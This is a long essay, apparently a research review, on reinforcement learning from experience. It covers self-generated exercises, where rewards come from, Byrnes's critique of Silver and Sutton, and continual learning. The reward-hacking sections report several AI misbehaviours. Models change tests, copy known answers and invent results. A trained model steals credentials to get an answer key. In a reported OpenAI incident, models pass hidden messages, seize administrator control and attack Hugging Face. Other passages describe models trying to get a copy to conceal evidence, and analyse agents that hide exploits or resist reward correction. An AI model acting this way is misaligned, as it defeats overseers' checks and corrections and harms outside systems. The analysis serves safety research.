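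Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had one model insert a bug into a real code repository and weaken the tests that would reveal it. In a second role, the same model is shown which tests were weakened and has to repair the code so that the original tests pass. Automatic checks confirm that the bug makes tests fail and that every changed file contributes to it. A failed repair can become a new, more complex bug. The reward for valid bugs is the same as in *Absolute Zero* except for its scale.

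| System | Base model | Source of truth | Improvement | Where it stalled or degenerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Running the program in Python | From 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests | A smaller version, with 3 billion parameters, levelled off on tasks like its exercises |
| *R-Zero* | Qwen3-4B-Base | A vote among the Solver's own answers | From 42.6 to 49.1 on mathematics tests | Fell to 46.5 in the fourth round |
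| Self-play SWE-RL | CWM-sft, with 32 billion parameters | Running the repository's tests | 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems | With simple instructions, the bugs shrank to trivial one-line changes |

Models trained on problems they made themselves matched or beat models trained on human-written ones. *Absolute Zero*'s model beat the best comparable model trained on human-written problems by 1.8 points. Wei and colleagues trained a second copy of their model on human-written descriptions and tests in the same software environments, and this copy trailed the self-play version throughout training. R-Zero only matched training on a human-labelled dataset, but a model trained with R-Zero first and then on the human data gained a further 2.35 points.

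These were fairly small models, and all had already learned from large amounts of human text and code. "Zero data", a phrase in the titles of *Absolute Zero* and *R-Zero*, applies only to the exercises. The scores for *Absolute Zero* and Self-play SWE-RL come from one attempt per problem, so they don't show whether the base models would have solved the same problems with more tries. Encouragingly, larger models gained more from *Absolute Zero*: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. Llama 3.1, a model from a different family, gained only 3.2 points, less than it did from human-written problems.

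### When the loop goes wrong

R-Zero's weakness is that it treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. If the Solver gives the same wrong answer six times out of ten and the right answer four times, the wrong answer wins the vote, and training then makes the right answer less likely. Huang and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to estimate how often the vote was right. The vote's estimated accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third.

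The Challenger's questions got harder, as intended. A Solver saved after the first round scored 59% on that round's questions and 47% on those from the third. But harder questions made the vote less reliable. All three model sizes tested eventually got worse with more training. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three. Bad answers in the training data are a likely cause.

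Khurram Javed objected that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good. These results count against the strongest form of his claim, because nobody has to judge each exercise when running a program can settle the answer. R-Zero supports a weaker form, since a model that judges its own work can train itself on its mistakes. People also still decided what kinds of exercise the programs would write and how to check the answers.

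Variety may be harder to achieve than the right difficulty. In *Absolute Zero*, training the proposer added only 1.4 points compared with just prompting it for exercises, while showing it earlier exercises and asking for something different added 3. Wei and colleagues found that rewarding the bug-writer according to how often the solver succeeded made almost no difference. They suspect that a single noisy solve rate gives the model too little information about what made a bug hard. Their instructions to the model mattered more, and the best results came from telling it either to remove substantial pieces of code or to undo past changes recorded in the repository's history.

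R-Zero is a partial exception. Training the Challenger raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by about 5 points, but raised the score of a model twice the size by less than 2. Variety mattered in R-Zero too, as removing a penalty for repetitive questions lowered the score by 3.3 points.

### Skills and facts

Wei and colleagues raise a more basic objection to systems that learn only from their own exercises. They imagine a person with nothing but a Python interpreter, who might master every detail of Python but would never discover what real software projects contain, because that doesn't follow from the rules of the language. Such a system can likewise become more skilled through practice, but it can't learn facts that are missing from both the model and its environment.

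How much this matters depends on the subject. The rules of Go and the axioms of mathematics determine a vast number of truths that nobody has worked out, and AlphaZero, without any outside information, found chess ideas that were new to grandmasters. In medicine, by contrast, an agent cannot discover an unknown side effect of a drug just by practising reasoning.

One remedy is to connect the loop to something outside it. Self-play SWE-RL does this with real repositories, although these are still human work. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a search engine. One model writes questions, some requiring several searches in a row, and another learns to answer them by searching. As the second model improves, the first gets less reward for simple questions, which pushes it towards harder ones. Searching lets the agent find facts it didn't know, but only those people have already written down.

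Other successors try to handle tasks whose answers have no simple check. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended generation, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver. A judge could let the method work on many more tasks, but if the judge is also a language model, its errors could spread through training, as the errors in R-Zero's votes did.

### Goals that nobody assigned

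In all of these systems, people decide what the agent should get better at. Edward Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that superhuman AI will need open-endedness, the ability to keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. Random noise doesn't qualify because there is nothing in it to learn, and neither does a fixed set of exercises, which stops being new. On this view, an agent limited to tasks that people have thought of will eventually run out of useful challenges. Zhao and colleagues give this reason for letting a model propose its own tasks.

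A related argument is that people often can't predict which discoveries will be useful. An agent that explores without a fixed target may learn a technique that later makes some other achievement possible, whereas an agent rewarded only for progress towards a target would have missed it.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether exploration of this kind teaches an agent anything. They put each of 13 agents on its own copy of a small simulated island for 30 hours. Each agent was the language model Claude Opus 4.7 running in a coding assistant. It received text descriptions of its surroundings and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received no task or score, although a file described them as curious, easily bored and interested in learning. Every hour, the island and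 the agent's working context reset, but the agent kept its notes.

The agents built towers, climbed hills, invented a form of bowling and arranged the cubes into pictures. They also ran experiments and wrote down the results. Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent an hour for each of four tasks it hadn't seen before, and did the same with 13 agents that had never been on the island.

| Task | 30-hour agents | 0-hour agents |
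|---|---|---|
| Build five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the island's highest point | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the highest point without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | About the same | About the same |

The model's weights never changed, so the difference had to come from the notes. To confirm this, the team deleted specific knowledge from them. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. One agent averaged six towers with its notes intact and two after the team deleted every mention of this trick. Its results on the other tasks didn't change.

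Some notes were harmful. One agent had written that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should build towers by throwing them. It built taller towers after the team deleted this false note. Another agent never recorded how to jump onto a platform, and it didn't get onto one in 30 hours or in the later tests.

Six agents discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump, which the island's designers didn't know. One agent got a block onto the highest point in 60 seconds with this technique in its notes, compared with 19 minutes without it. This is a small example of how agents can find a useful technique by exploring without an assigned task. It also shows that an agent can learn new facts from a simulation, at least about the simulation itself.

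The comparison doesn't show that free exploration is better than practice with assigned goals, because the other agents had no practice. A third group that spent its 30 hours on assigned tasks would have tested that. The exploring agents also chose goals, such as bowling and drawing constellations, that they had learned about from human text.

### Learning the learning rule

People usually also design the rule that turns experience into changes to the network, such as temporal-difference learning or GRPO. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learned such a rule. Silver also worked on this project, known as DiscoRL.

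DiscoRL has two levels of learning. At the lower level, a population of agents learns to act in many environments, using the current version of the rule. At the upper level, the program adjusts the rule so that agents trained with it earn more reward. The rule determines how each agent updates its policy and a set of predictions. In ordinary RL, people decide what an agent should predict, such as its total future reward, but DiscoRL leaves this open. The predictions it arrived at contained information about coming events, including large rewards and how uncertain the agent's future choices would be.

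*Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that a rule called Disco57 averaged 13.86 across the middle half of its results on Atari games, on a scale where 1 is the level of a human tester. This beat earlier rules designed by people. Disco57 also worked on games that weren't used to discover it, including NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game. A second rule, learned from a more varied set of environments, did even better.

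DiscoRL was more successful at automated algorithm design than the language-model agents in Epoch AI's experiment, which failed to match a recent human-designed training method. Epoch's agents had to come up with ideas and test them in a limited number of runs, whereas DiscoRL made many small adjustments to its learning rule based on the experience of a large population of agents. That experience came from environments that ran fast and had clear scores, and people had designed the procedure for improving the rule. Oh and colleagues expect that automated methods may eventually lead the design of RL algorithms, given enough data and computing power.

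## Where rewards come from outside games, and how they go wrong

Self-play, proof search and self-made exercises worked best when there was a reliable way to tell who had won or whether an answer was right. Most human work has no rulebook or proof checker, so an agent learning it from experience needs another source of reward.

A win at Go is exactly what the player wants, and a program can check for it as soon as the game ends. A doctor wants patients to live long and well, but no instrument measures that, the result can take decades, and nobody can replay a patient's life without a treatment to see what difference it made. If a hospital rewarded an agent only for the share of its patients who survived, the agent could raise its score by turning away the sickest. A manager can increase this year's profit by cutting maintenance, but the equipment will break down more often later. In science,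 the importance of a result may become clear only after other people have built on it. Citation counts are available sooner, but researchers can inflate them by citing one another.

### Substitutes for a win

Developers can ask people to rate the agent's work or use a learned grader, which is either a neural network that predicts people's ratings or a language model that follows a rubric (a written list of criteria). The other options are verifiable rewards from automatic checks, such as unit tests, and grounded rewards from measured outcomes.

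| Source of reward | Accuracy | Delay | Cost | How an agent can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Limited by what the rater can judge | Minutes to days | High, because people have to read the work | Sound convincing or flatter the rater |
| Learned graders and rubrics | Limited by the ratings or criteria behind them | Seconds | Low once built | Find features that the grader overvalues |
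| Automatic checks | Exact, but only for what they cover | Seconds to hours | Usually low to run, but someone has to write them | Pass the check without doing the task |
| Measured outcomes | Real effects, mixed with noise and other causes | Seconds to decades | From almost nothing to a full clinical trial | Tamper with the measurement, or improve it in a harmful way |

Learned graders can score millions of answers, but training amplifies their quirks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a harmless case. OpenAI built a grader to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and the grader happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with this grader mentioned such creatures more often. OpenAI used some of those models' answers to train new models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning goblins excessively.

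Software tests are less reliable than proof checkers. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) notes that tests sometimes accept wrong solutions and reject right ones, that code that passes them isn't always what users wanted, and that running them slows training. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team tried four kinds of reward for coding agents: tests, rubrics, users' responses and a second agent that inspects the work. Careful design reduced reward hacking and improved results. But the team concluded that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, so developers have to keep improving the reward too.

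Long research projects are even harder to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, finds that verifying an agent's behaviour is often a bigger obstacle than limits on its raw ability. Where no good check exists, models may not learn to make an effort. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that current models seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that a program can't score, though this is an impression from using them, not a measurement.

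### A reward that combines many signals

Silver and Sutton prefer measured outcomes to human ratings. They accept that no single measurement would suit a general assistant, so they propose a neural network that computes the reward. It takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs one number. The network might return exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish, or combine heart rate, sleep and steps if they want to get fitter.

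Learning then happens at two levels. At the lower level, the agent changes its behaviour to earn more reward. At the upper level, training uses the user's reports of how satisfied they are to adjust the reward network, so that pursuing its reward satisfies the user more. A fitness tracker supplies measurements all day and the user only has to comment now and then, so a small amount of human data could guide a lot of learning.

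Silver and Sutton give no formula for the fitness reward, but a simple one is enough to try out the idea:

reward = steps in thousands + hours of sleep − resting heart rate / 10

A user who takes 5,000 steps a day, sleeps seven hours and has a resting heart rate of 70 starts with a reward of 5. The table shows four ways the agent might raise it. The shaken tracker and the drugged sleep are adapted from Steven Byrnes's *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a critique of the proposal.

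| What the agent arranges | Steps | Sleep | Heart rate | Reward | Reward if steps stop counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sensible exercise plan | 8,000 | 7.5 hours | 64 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| The tracker attached to a shaking machine | 30,000 | 7 hours | 70 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| A sedative every night | 5,000 | 10 hours | 66 | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| So much running that it causes an injury next year | 20,000 | 7.5 hours | 58 | 21.7 | 1.7 |

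At first the shaking machine earns by far the most reward. The user would soon notice and complain, and the network might respond by ignoring steps. The sedative would then earn the most. The user may feel groggy, but can't give useful feedback until they realise that the sedative is the cause.

Too much running is harder to correct, because the user may feel fitter and report satisfaction for months before the injury. It also equals or beats the sensible plan on all three measurements, so no choice of weights will make the sensible plan score higher as long as the agent is rewarded for more steps, more sleep and a lower heart rate. A neural network can do more than change three weights, and could learn to take account of reported pain, for example. But it would need feedback showing that something was wrong, which users can't give until they notice a problem.

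### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes works on how to give RL agents safe motives. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that future powerful AI will learn mainly by RL, but thinks their proposal would produce agents indifferent to whether people live or die. His argument has roughly these premises.

1. An RL agent cares about people for their own sake only if something in its reward makes it do so.
2. Every reward that Silver and Sutton suggest would be highest for some harmful behaviour.
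3. User feedback is also a signal the agent can manipulate, for instance by pressuring the user into giving praise.
4. Choosing flexibly among rewards doesn't help if all of them are dangerous.
5. Developers now deal with bad behaviour by switching the agent off, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. A sufficiently good planner will expect this and plan around it.
6. So the proposal will appear to work well until agents reach a certain level of ability, and then fail catastrophically.

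Whether the first premise holds depends on how the agent was trained. Byrnes thinks that language models get most of their behaviour from imitating people, so a model that seems kind probably isn't hiding complete indifference. He doesn't say the same of agents that learn almost everything through RL. His objection therefore applies more strongly to an agent trained without human data, like the one Silver's company wants to build, than to a language model with some RL added. It applies more to language models as developers add more RL.

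Byrnes supports the second premise with examples, and he challenges Silver and Sutton to write down a reward function, promising to explain how an agent could game it. This doesn't prove that every reward is dangerous, and Byrnes thinks a safe one probably exists, because something in the human brain makes kindness rewarding to most people. But nobody knows how to reproduce it. Training also doesn't always find the highest-scoring behaviour. A weak agent may never think of the shaking machine, so a flawed reward can work for a long time.

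In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that designers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. Language-model graders partly avoid this limit, since a rubric can state in plain words that the agent must not drug the user. But the agent then has an incentive to find behaviour that the grader misjudges. The goblins also show that even a harmless preference in a grader can spread through training.

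Even a perfect reward might not be enough, because an agent plans with its value function, which can differ from the reward in situations the agent hasn't met. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug, even though it would feel good, because they don't want to become addicted. Similarly, an agent might resist a change to its reward because the change would make it stop pursuing what it now values.

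### Can people correct the reward as they go?

Silver and Sutton write that misaligned rewards "can often be incrementally corrected over time by trial and error". In their example, if an agent started making too many paperclips, people would show concern, and the reward would change long before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to people revising the goals they set for one another when somebody games those goals. Byrnes quotes Silver as saying in a podcast, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers".

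Whether this works depends on what the agent can foresee and influence. Suppose honest work earns 1 point a day and an exploit earns 3. If the agent uses the exploit openly, the user notices after ten days and changes the reward so that only honest work earns points. Hiding the exploit takes effort and reduces its reward to 2.5 points a day, but the user never finds out.

| Strategy | Total over 300 days |
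|---|---|
| Honest work | 300 |
| Open exploit, corrected after 10 days | 30 + 290 = 320 |
| Hidden exploit | 750 |

An agent that doesn't foresee the correction will probably use the exploit openly, get caught and end up doing honest work, as Silver and Sutton hope. An agent that foresees the correction but can't hide anything may still cheat for ten days, but the correction works. If it can hide the exploit, it has a strong incentive to do so, even if it has no ill will or survival instinct.

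The example assumes that the agent counts the points it will actually receive, including any under a new reward. Such an agent has no incentive to resist correction, but it gains by steering the user towards a reward that is easy to earn. An agent that judges the future by its present reward, however, has an incentive to prevent the correction. Collecting more feedback solves neither problem if the agent can influence the feedback.

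Designers could weaken these incentives by rewarding only short-term results, because the agent would then gain nothing from misleading the user about next month. Byrnes acknowledges this, but points out that this approach gives up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Designers could also take measurements that the agent can't reach or predict. That seems feasible for a fitness assistant, but harder for an agent that runs a company's computers.

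### Reward hacking by language models

Language models trained with RL already game their tests. The rates below come from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models; *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026); and Rogero's review, which reports results from METR and the software company Cursor.

| Model | Tasks | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
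| OpenAI's o3 (early version) | HCAST, a large set of mainly software tasks | 0.7% of runs | METR |
| OpenAI's o3 (early version) | One AI research task from RE-Bench | Every run | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Multi-step work with files and tools | 0% | Thaman |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | The same work with files and tools | 13.9% | Thaman |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of MirrorCode, a software test | About 80% of attempts | Rogero |
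| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro, real software problems | 63% of successful solutions copied a known answer | Rogero |

These rates aren't directly comparable because they depend heavily on the task and on what counts as cheating. For example, o3 cheated over 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST, perhaps because it could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. Ways agents cheat include changing the tests, taking answers from files that weren't part of the task, skipping required steps and inventing their results, and writing solutions that work only on the visible examples.

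The models often understand that they are cheating. In one case, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, it planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs both with and without an instruction not to cheat.

Cheating can also make a model's ability hard to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long humans take to do software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither figure, and it had detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

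RL seems to make models cheat more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models from before and after RL training for reasoning. The cheating rate rose in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat. Thaman's comparison also suggests that RL increases cheating. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and pre-training, cheated only 0.6% of the time, but the two models differ in all their later training, not just RL.

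### Does the behaviour spread?

The models in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' study were trained mainly on mathematics and code, although some also had RL on other tasks. Cheating still increased by an average of 43% in non-programming tests, compared with 301% in programming tests. In one non-programming test, a sales agent could meet its quota by recording invalid sales. In another, a customer service agent could avoid sending angry customers the link to a rating form.

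Evidence on whether reward hacking leads to worse behaviour is mixed. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tests. It scored 0% on the main test for broad misalignment, but became more deceptive about its use of tools as training went on.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, deliberately trained two open models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks that allowed cheating. The models also cheated on some new tasks, but often gave up after one attempt. They showed almost no other bad behaviour, even though a different kind of training could make both broadly misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive for reward, but can't rule out that longer or better-tuned training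 would have had a stronger effect.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found much worse behaviour in a larger model. They trained it on 80 of the company's own RL environments, chosen because a model could cheat in them. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. But the trained model appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader or where no misbehaviour would score well.

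In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly models favor what a grader rewards. They took versions of o3 saved at different points in an RL run that had no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on invented documents about what graders reward. One copy was taught that the grader rewarded a certain coding style while the user or OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite, and the other was taught the reverse. If each copy follows what it was taught about the grader, the two will write different code, and the size of the difference shows how strongly they favor the style the grader rewards.

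As RL went on, the o3 versions sided with the grader more often. In a separate test, a late version's honesty depended much more than an early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model like this could pass an honesty test by guessing that it was being tested for honesty.

Reward hacking can clearly spread to other tasks that have a score, and in at least one large model it led to seriously harmful behaviour. There is less evidence that it changes how models behave when nothing is grading them. Even if it doesn't, that would be only limited reassurance about the agents Silver and Sutton describe, because they would receive rewards continuously.

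### Fixes and their limits

Thaman found that simple measures to prevent exploits, such as removing the model's access to files it didn't need, cut cheating by 88% without lowering the success rate. But some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did cheat on harder versions.

Punishing an agent when a monitor catches it cheating is riskier. METR warns that this also rewards cheating the monitor misses. It recommends using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then fixing them, which gradually corrects the task instead of the agent.

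A 2026 incident at OpenAI shows how such repairs can fail. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access, repaired the flaws and continued training. Days later, the models found another way to communicate through the same system. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on a test.

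OpenAI had closed particular routes but left the incentive in place, as in the fitness example, where the sedative becomes the best choice once steps stop counting. The incident doesn't establish that the models foresaw OpenAI's repairs and planned around them, as Byrnes's fifth premise requires. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol comes closer to showing this, because the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected these attempts, but said it might worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

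Byrnes was more optimistic about language models in the short term. In a comment on his 2025 post, he called o3's dishonesty a minor problem that companies would correct "in the very near future without any new ideas". The cheating of 2026 suggests that ordinary fixes are harder than he expected, though it doesn't settle his argument about much more capable agents.

### Questions that the future answers

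Forecasting gives language models a reward that is grounded in real events and easy to compute. A model estimates the probability of an event, such as a party winning an election, and is scored once the result is known. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

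The score is fair on average but very noisy. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and a forecast of 60% has a slightly worse 0.22. On any one question like this, the 60% forecast still has a 30% chance of scoring better. The expected difference would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck, after about 340 independent questions of this kind.

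The noise also causes trouble for GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group. Suppose a model makes two forecasts, 70% and 100%, for an event that has a 70% chance of happening. With only two answers, the better one always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their scores are. The 100% forecast is better whenever the event happens, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training makes the model overconfident. Without the division, the 100% forecast has an average advantage of −0.045, so training favours the 70% forecast.

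Waiting for results would make training very slow, since many forecasting questions take months to resolve. Developers can avoid the wait by using questions that have already been resolved, as long as the answers came after the model's training data ended. If the model can search for information, they also have to limit it to pages that existed when the question was asked, because a later news story could reveal the answer.

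A model that only predicts has few ways to game the result, though on widely discussed questions it can score well by copying other people's forecasts. An agent that can also act might make its own predictions come true. The outcomes of past questions don't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently, which is what a doctor or manager most needs to know.

### Waiting for physical experiments

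An agent usually has to take an action and wait to find out what the action causes. If each experiment in a materials laboratory takes a week, the agent gets 52 rounds of results a year. Running 1,000 experiments at once would give it 52,000 results, but still only 52 chances to use one round to plan the next. Silver and Sutton call this delay a possible "natural brake" on AI's self-improvement.

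An agent could learn more from each round by choosing better experiments, or do some of the work in simulation if the simulator is accurate enough. It could also use an early substitute for the outcome, such as whether a cancer drug shrinks tumours, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. But some drugs shrink tumours without extending life, and an agent rewarded for shrinkage might learn to find more drugs like these.

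The delay also slows the correction of bad rewards. If a treatment's harm takes five years to appear, an agent could recommend the treatment for five years before anyone has a reason to change the reward. Substitute measures that give results faster would speed up the agent's learning, but the harm would still take five years to appear.

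## Learning that does not stop after training

An agent can learn from a harm that takes years to appear only if it can still learn when the harm appears. Most language models in use no longer learn the way they did in training, because their weights are fixed. Continual learning means that an agent keeps learning throughout its use without losing earlier skills. Some forecasts of superhuman AI depend on when agents will be able to do this. Researchers disagree about how hard it is to achieve and whether it requires changing the weights.

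### Weights, notes and context

An agent can keep what it learns in three places.

| Place | How a lesson gets there | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training adjusts the numbers in the network | Until later training overwrites it | New training can damage old skills |
| Notes in files | The agent writes the lesson down and reads it again later | As long as the file exists | The agent has to find the right note, and a false one misleads it |
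| Context | The text of the current session includes what happened earlier | Until the session ends or the text gets too long | Space is limited |

Sutton counts only changes to the weights as learning. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he describes a language model in use as "something that doesn't learn at all anymore". He argues that the model got its concepts from training its weights, and that an agent should be able to keep forming new ones. Javed adds that new text changes only the model's state, and that training has already determined how the model responds to each state.

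Javed illustrates what is missing with people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, because their way of walking relied on that sense. Over two or three years, they learn to walk again by watching their feet. Javed accepts that Cursor's Tab, a program that completes programmers' code, learns continually, because the company updates its weights with data from many users. But one user can't teach their own copy something specific.

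The main reply is that an agent's behaviour depends on the text in its context as well as its weights, so new text can change what it does while the weights stay fixed. Similarly, a computer's processor doesn't change after it leaves the factory, but new software lets it do things its designers never thought of. The essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had learned how to learn from the text it was given. A footnote in the 2025 paper that Sutton himself co-wrote counts adapting within a context as reinforcement learning.

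In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) list three advantages of learning through text. It avoids the cost of retraining, it can work after only a few experiences, and people can read what the agent has learned. They also used RL to train a small model to read records of another model's attempts at a batch of tasks and rewrite that model's instructions. The small model earned more reward if the other model then did better on the same batch. On most kinds of task it hadn't trained on, it wrote more useful instructions than an untrained version did. So training the weights once can make an agent better at learning later, when its weights no longer change.

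The disagreement is about what knowledge can be written down. Facts and procedures fit easily into notes, but nobody could relearn to walk from a page of instructions. Much professional skill may fall in between. After a year's work in a new branch of mathematics, a mathematician can write down the theorems they proved, but will find it much harder to put into words their sense of which approaches are promising.

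### Why new training erases old skills

If the weights have to change, the obvious approach is to keep training on each new experience. But training on something new can ruin performance on something old, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A very small model can show how this happens. A courier's program predicts that a delivery will take *a* hours on a clear day and *a* + *b* hours when it snows. It has been trained only on clear days, when deliveries took one hour, so *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Then a delivery in snow takes three hours instead of the predicted one. The error is 2, and the program increases both weights, *a* and *b*, by that error times a step size.

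| Step size for a | Step size for b | New a | New b | Prediction in snow | Prediction on a clear day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3 hours | 1.1 hours |

Both versions now predict the snowy delivery correctly, but the first no longer predicts clear-day delivery times correctly. The second's clear-day predictions are still mostly right, because the weight they depend on hardly changed. In a large network, many skills share the same weights, and nobody knows in advance which weights should stay unchanged.

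Developers usually avoid forgetting by training on large batches that mix many kinds of example, as Cursor does. That doesn't help an agent that learns from a single stream of experience. Sutton says forgetting is "totally curable". The first part of his cure is to give every weight its own step size and have the network learn the step sizes too. Most step sizes would become tiny, so a new example would change only the weights that need to change. The second part is to keep adding units (artificial neurons) to the network and see which prove useful.

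Javed doesn't think developers could apply these methods to an existing language model. The network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else, so they would need to train a new model from scratch. Sutton hopes to get the two parts working well together in the next couple of years, so the claim that the problem is curable is still a prediction.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

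A network can also lose plasticity, meaning it gets worse at learning new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones. The best-known demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, 2024), published in *Nature*.

One experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for a long series of small tasks. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, after training on 1,200 images. With 1,000 kinds of object, there are about half a million possible pairs. The tasks don't get harder over time, so a falling score means the network is learning less well. With standard training, the networks got up to 88% of test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, or worse. A linear network is a much simpler model that can't build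 up intermediate concepts.

In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, but it fell behind after 40 kinds, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting wasn't the cause, because the network kept training on the old kinds as new ones were added.

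The results were more dramatic in RL, where a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which developers also use to train language models from human feedback. When the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps, the robot adapted less well after each change. Even with constant friction, it improved for only about 3 million steps, and by 20 million it was failing in every episode. An RL agent's data changes as its behaviour changes, so it may need to keep adapting even when its surroundings stay the same.

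Many units in these networks had become dormant, meaning they almost never responded to any input, and others had become too similar to one another. A new network has a wide variety of units because its weights start out random. Training reduces this variety and does nothing to restore it.

### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard way to work out how each weight contributed to an error. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a step that replaces a few little-used units with fresh random ones. It keeps a running score u of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

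u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's current output, and Σ|w| is the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or has little effect on the next layer. After each ordinary training update, the algorithm does the following in every layer:

1. It updates each unit's score and age.
2. It multiplies the number of units above a minimum age by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a counter.
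3. When the counter passes 1, it picks the lowest-scoring of these older units and subtracts 1 from the counter.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights to zero, and resets its score and age.

The new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so it doesn't affect the network's output at first and the replacement does little damage. But zero weights also give the unit a score of zero, so the algorithm doesn't replace new units until they have had time to become useful. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the last layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 0.00001, so the algorithm replaced about one unit in that layer every 200 updates.

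That was enough to remove the loss of plasticity in this experiment. On the series of ImageNet pairs, the method kept working for 5,000 tasks and did better than the alternatives. With constant friction, the walking robot kept improving for all 50 million steps, though this also required a slight penalty on large weights. A simpler method that only penalised large weights also preserved plasticity on the ImageNet pairs.

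The experiments offer less support for Sutton's claim about forgetting because they were designed to measure plasticity. They also used small networks, and Dohare and colleagues wrote that a systematic study of large language models would cost too much.

### Do language models have the same problem?

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the problem in GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle with fresh text for up to 48 rounds. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly it learned.

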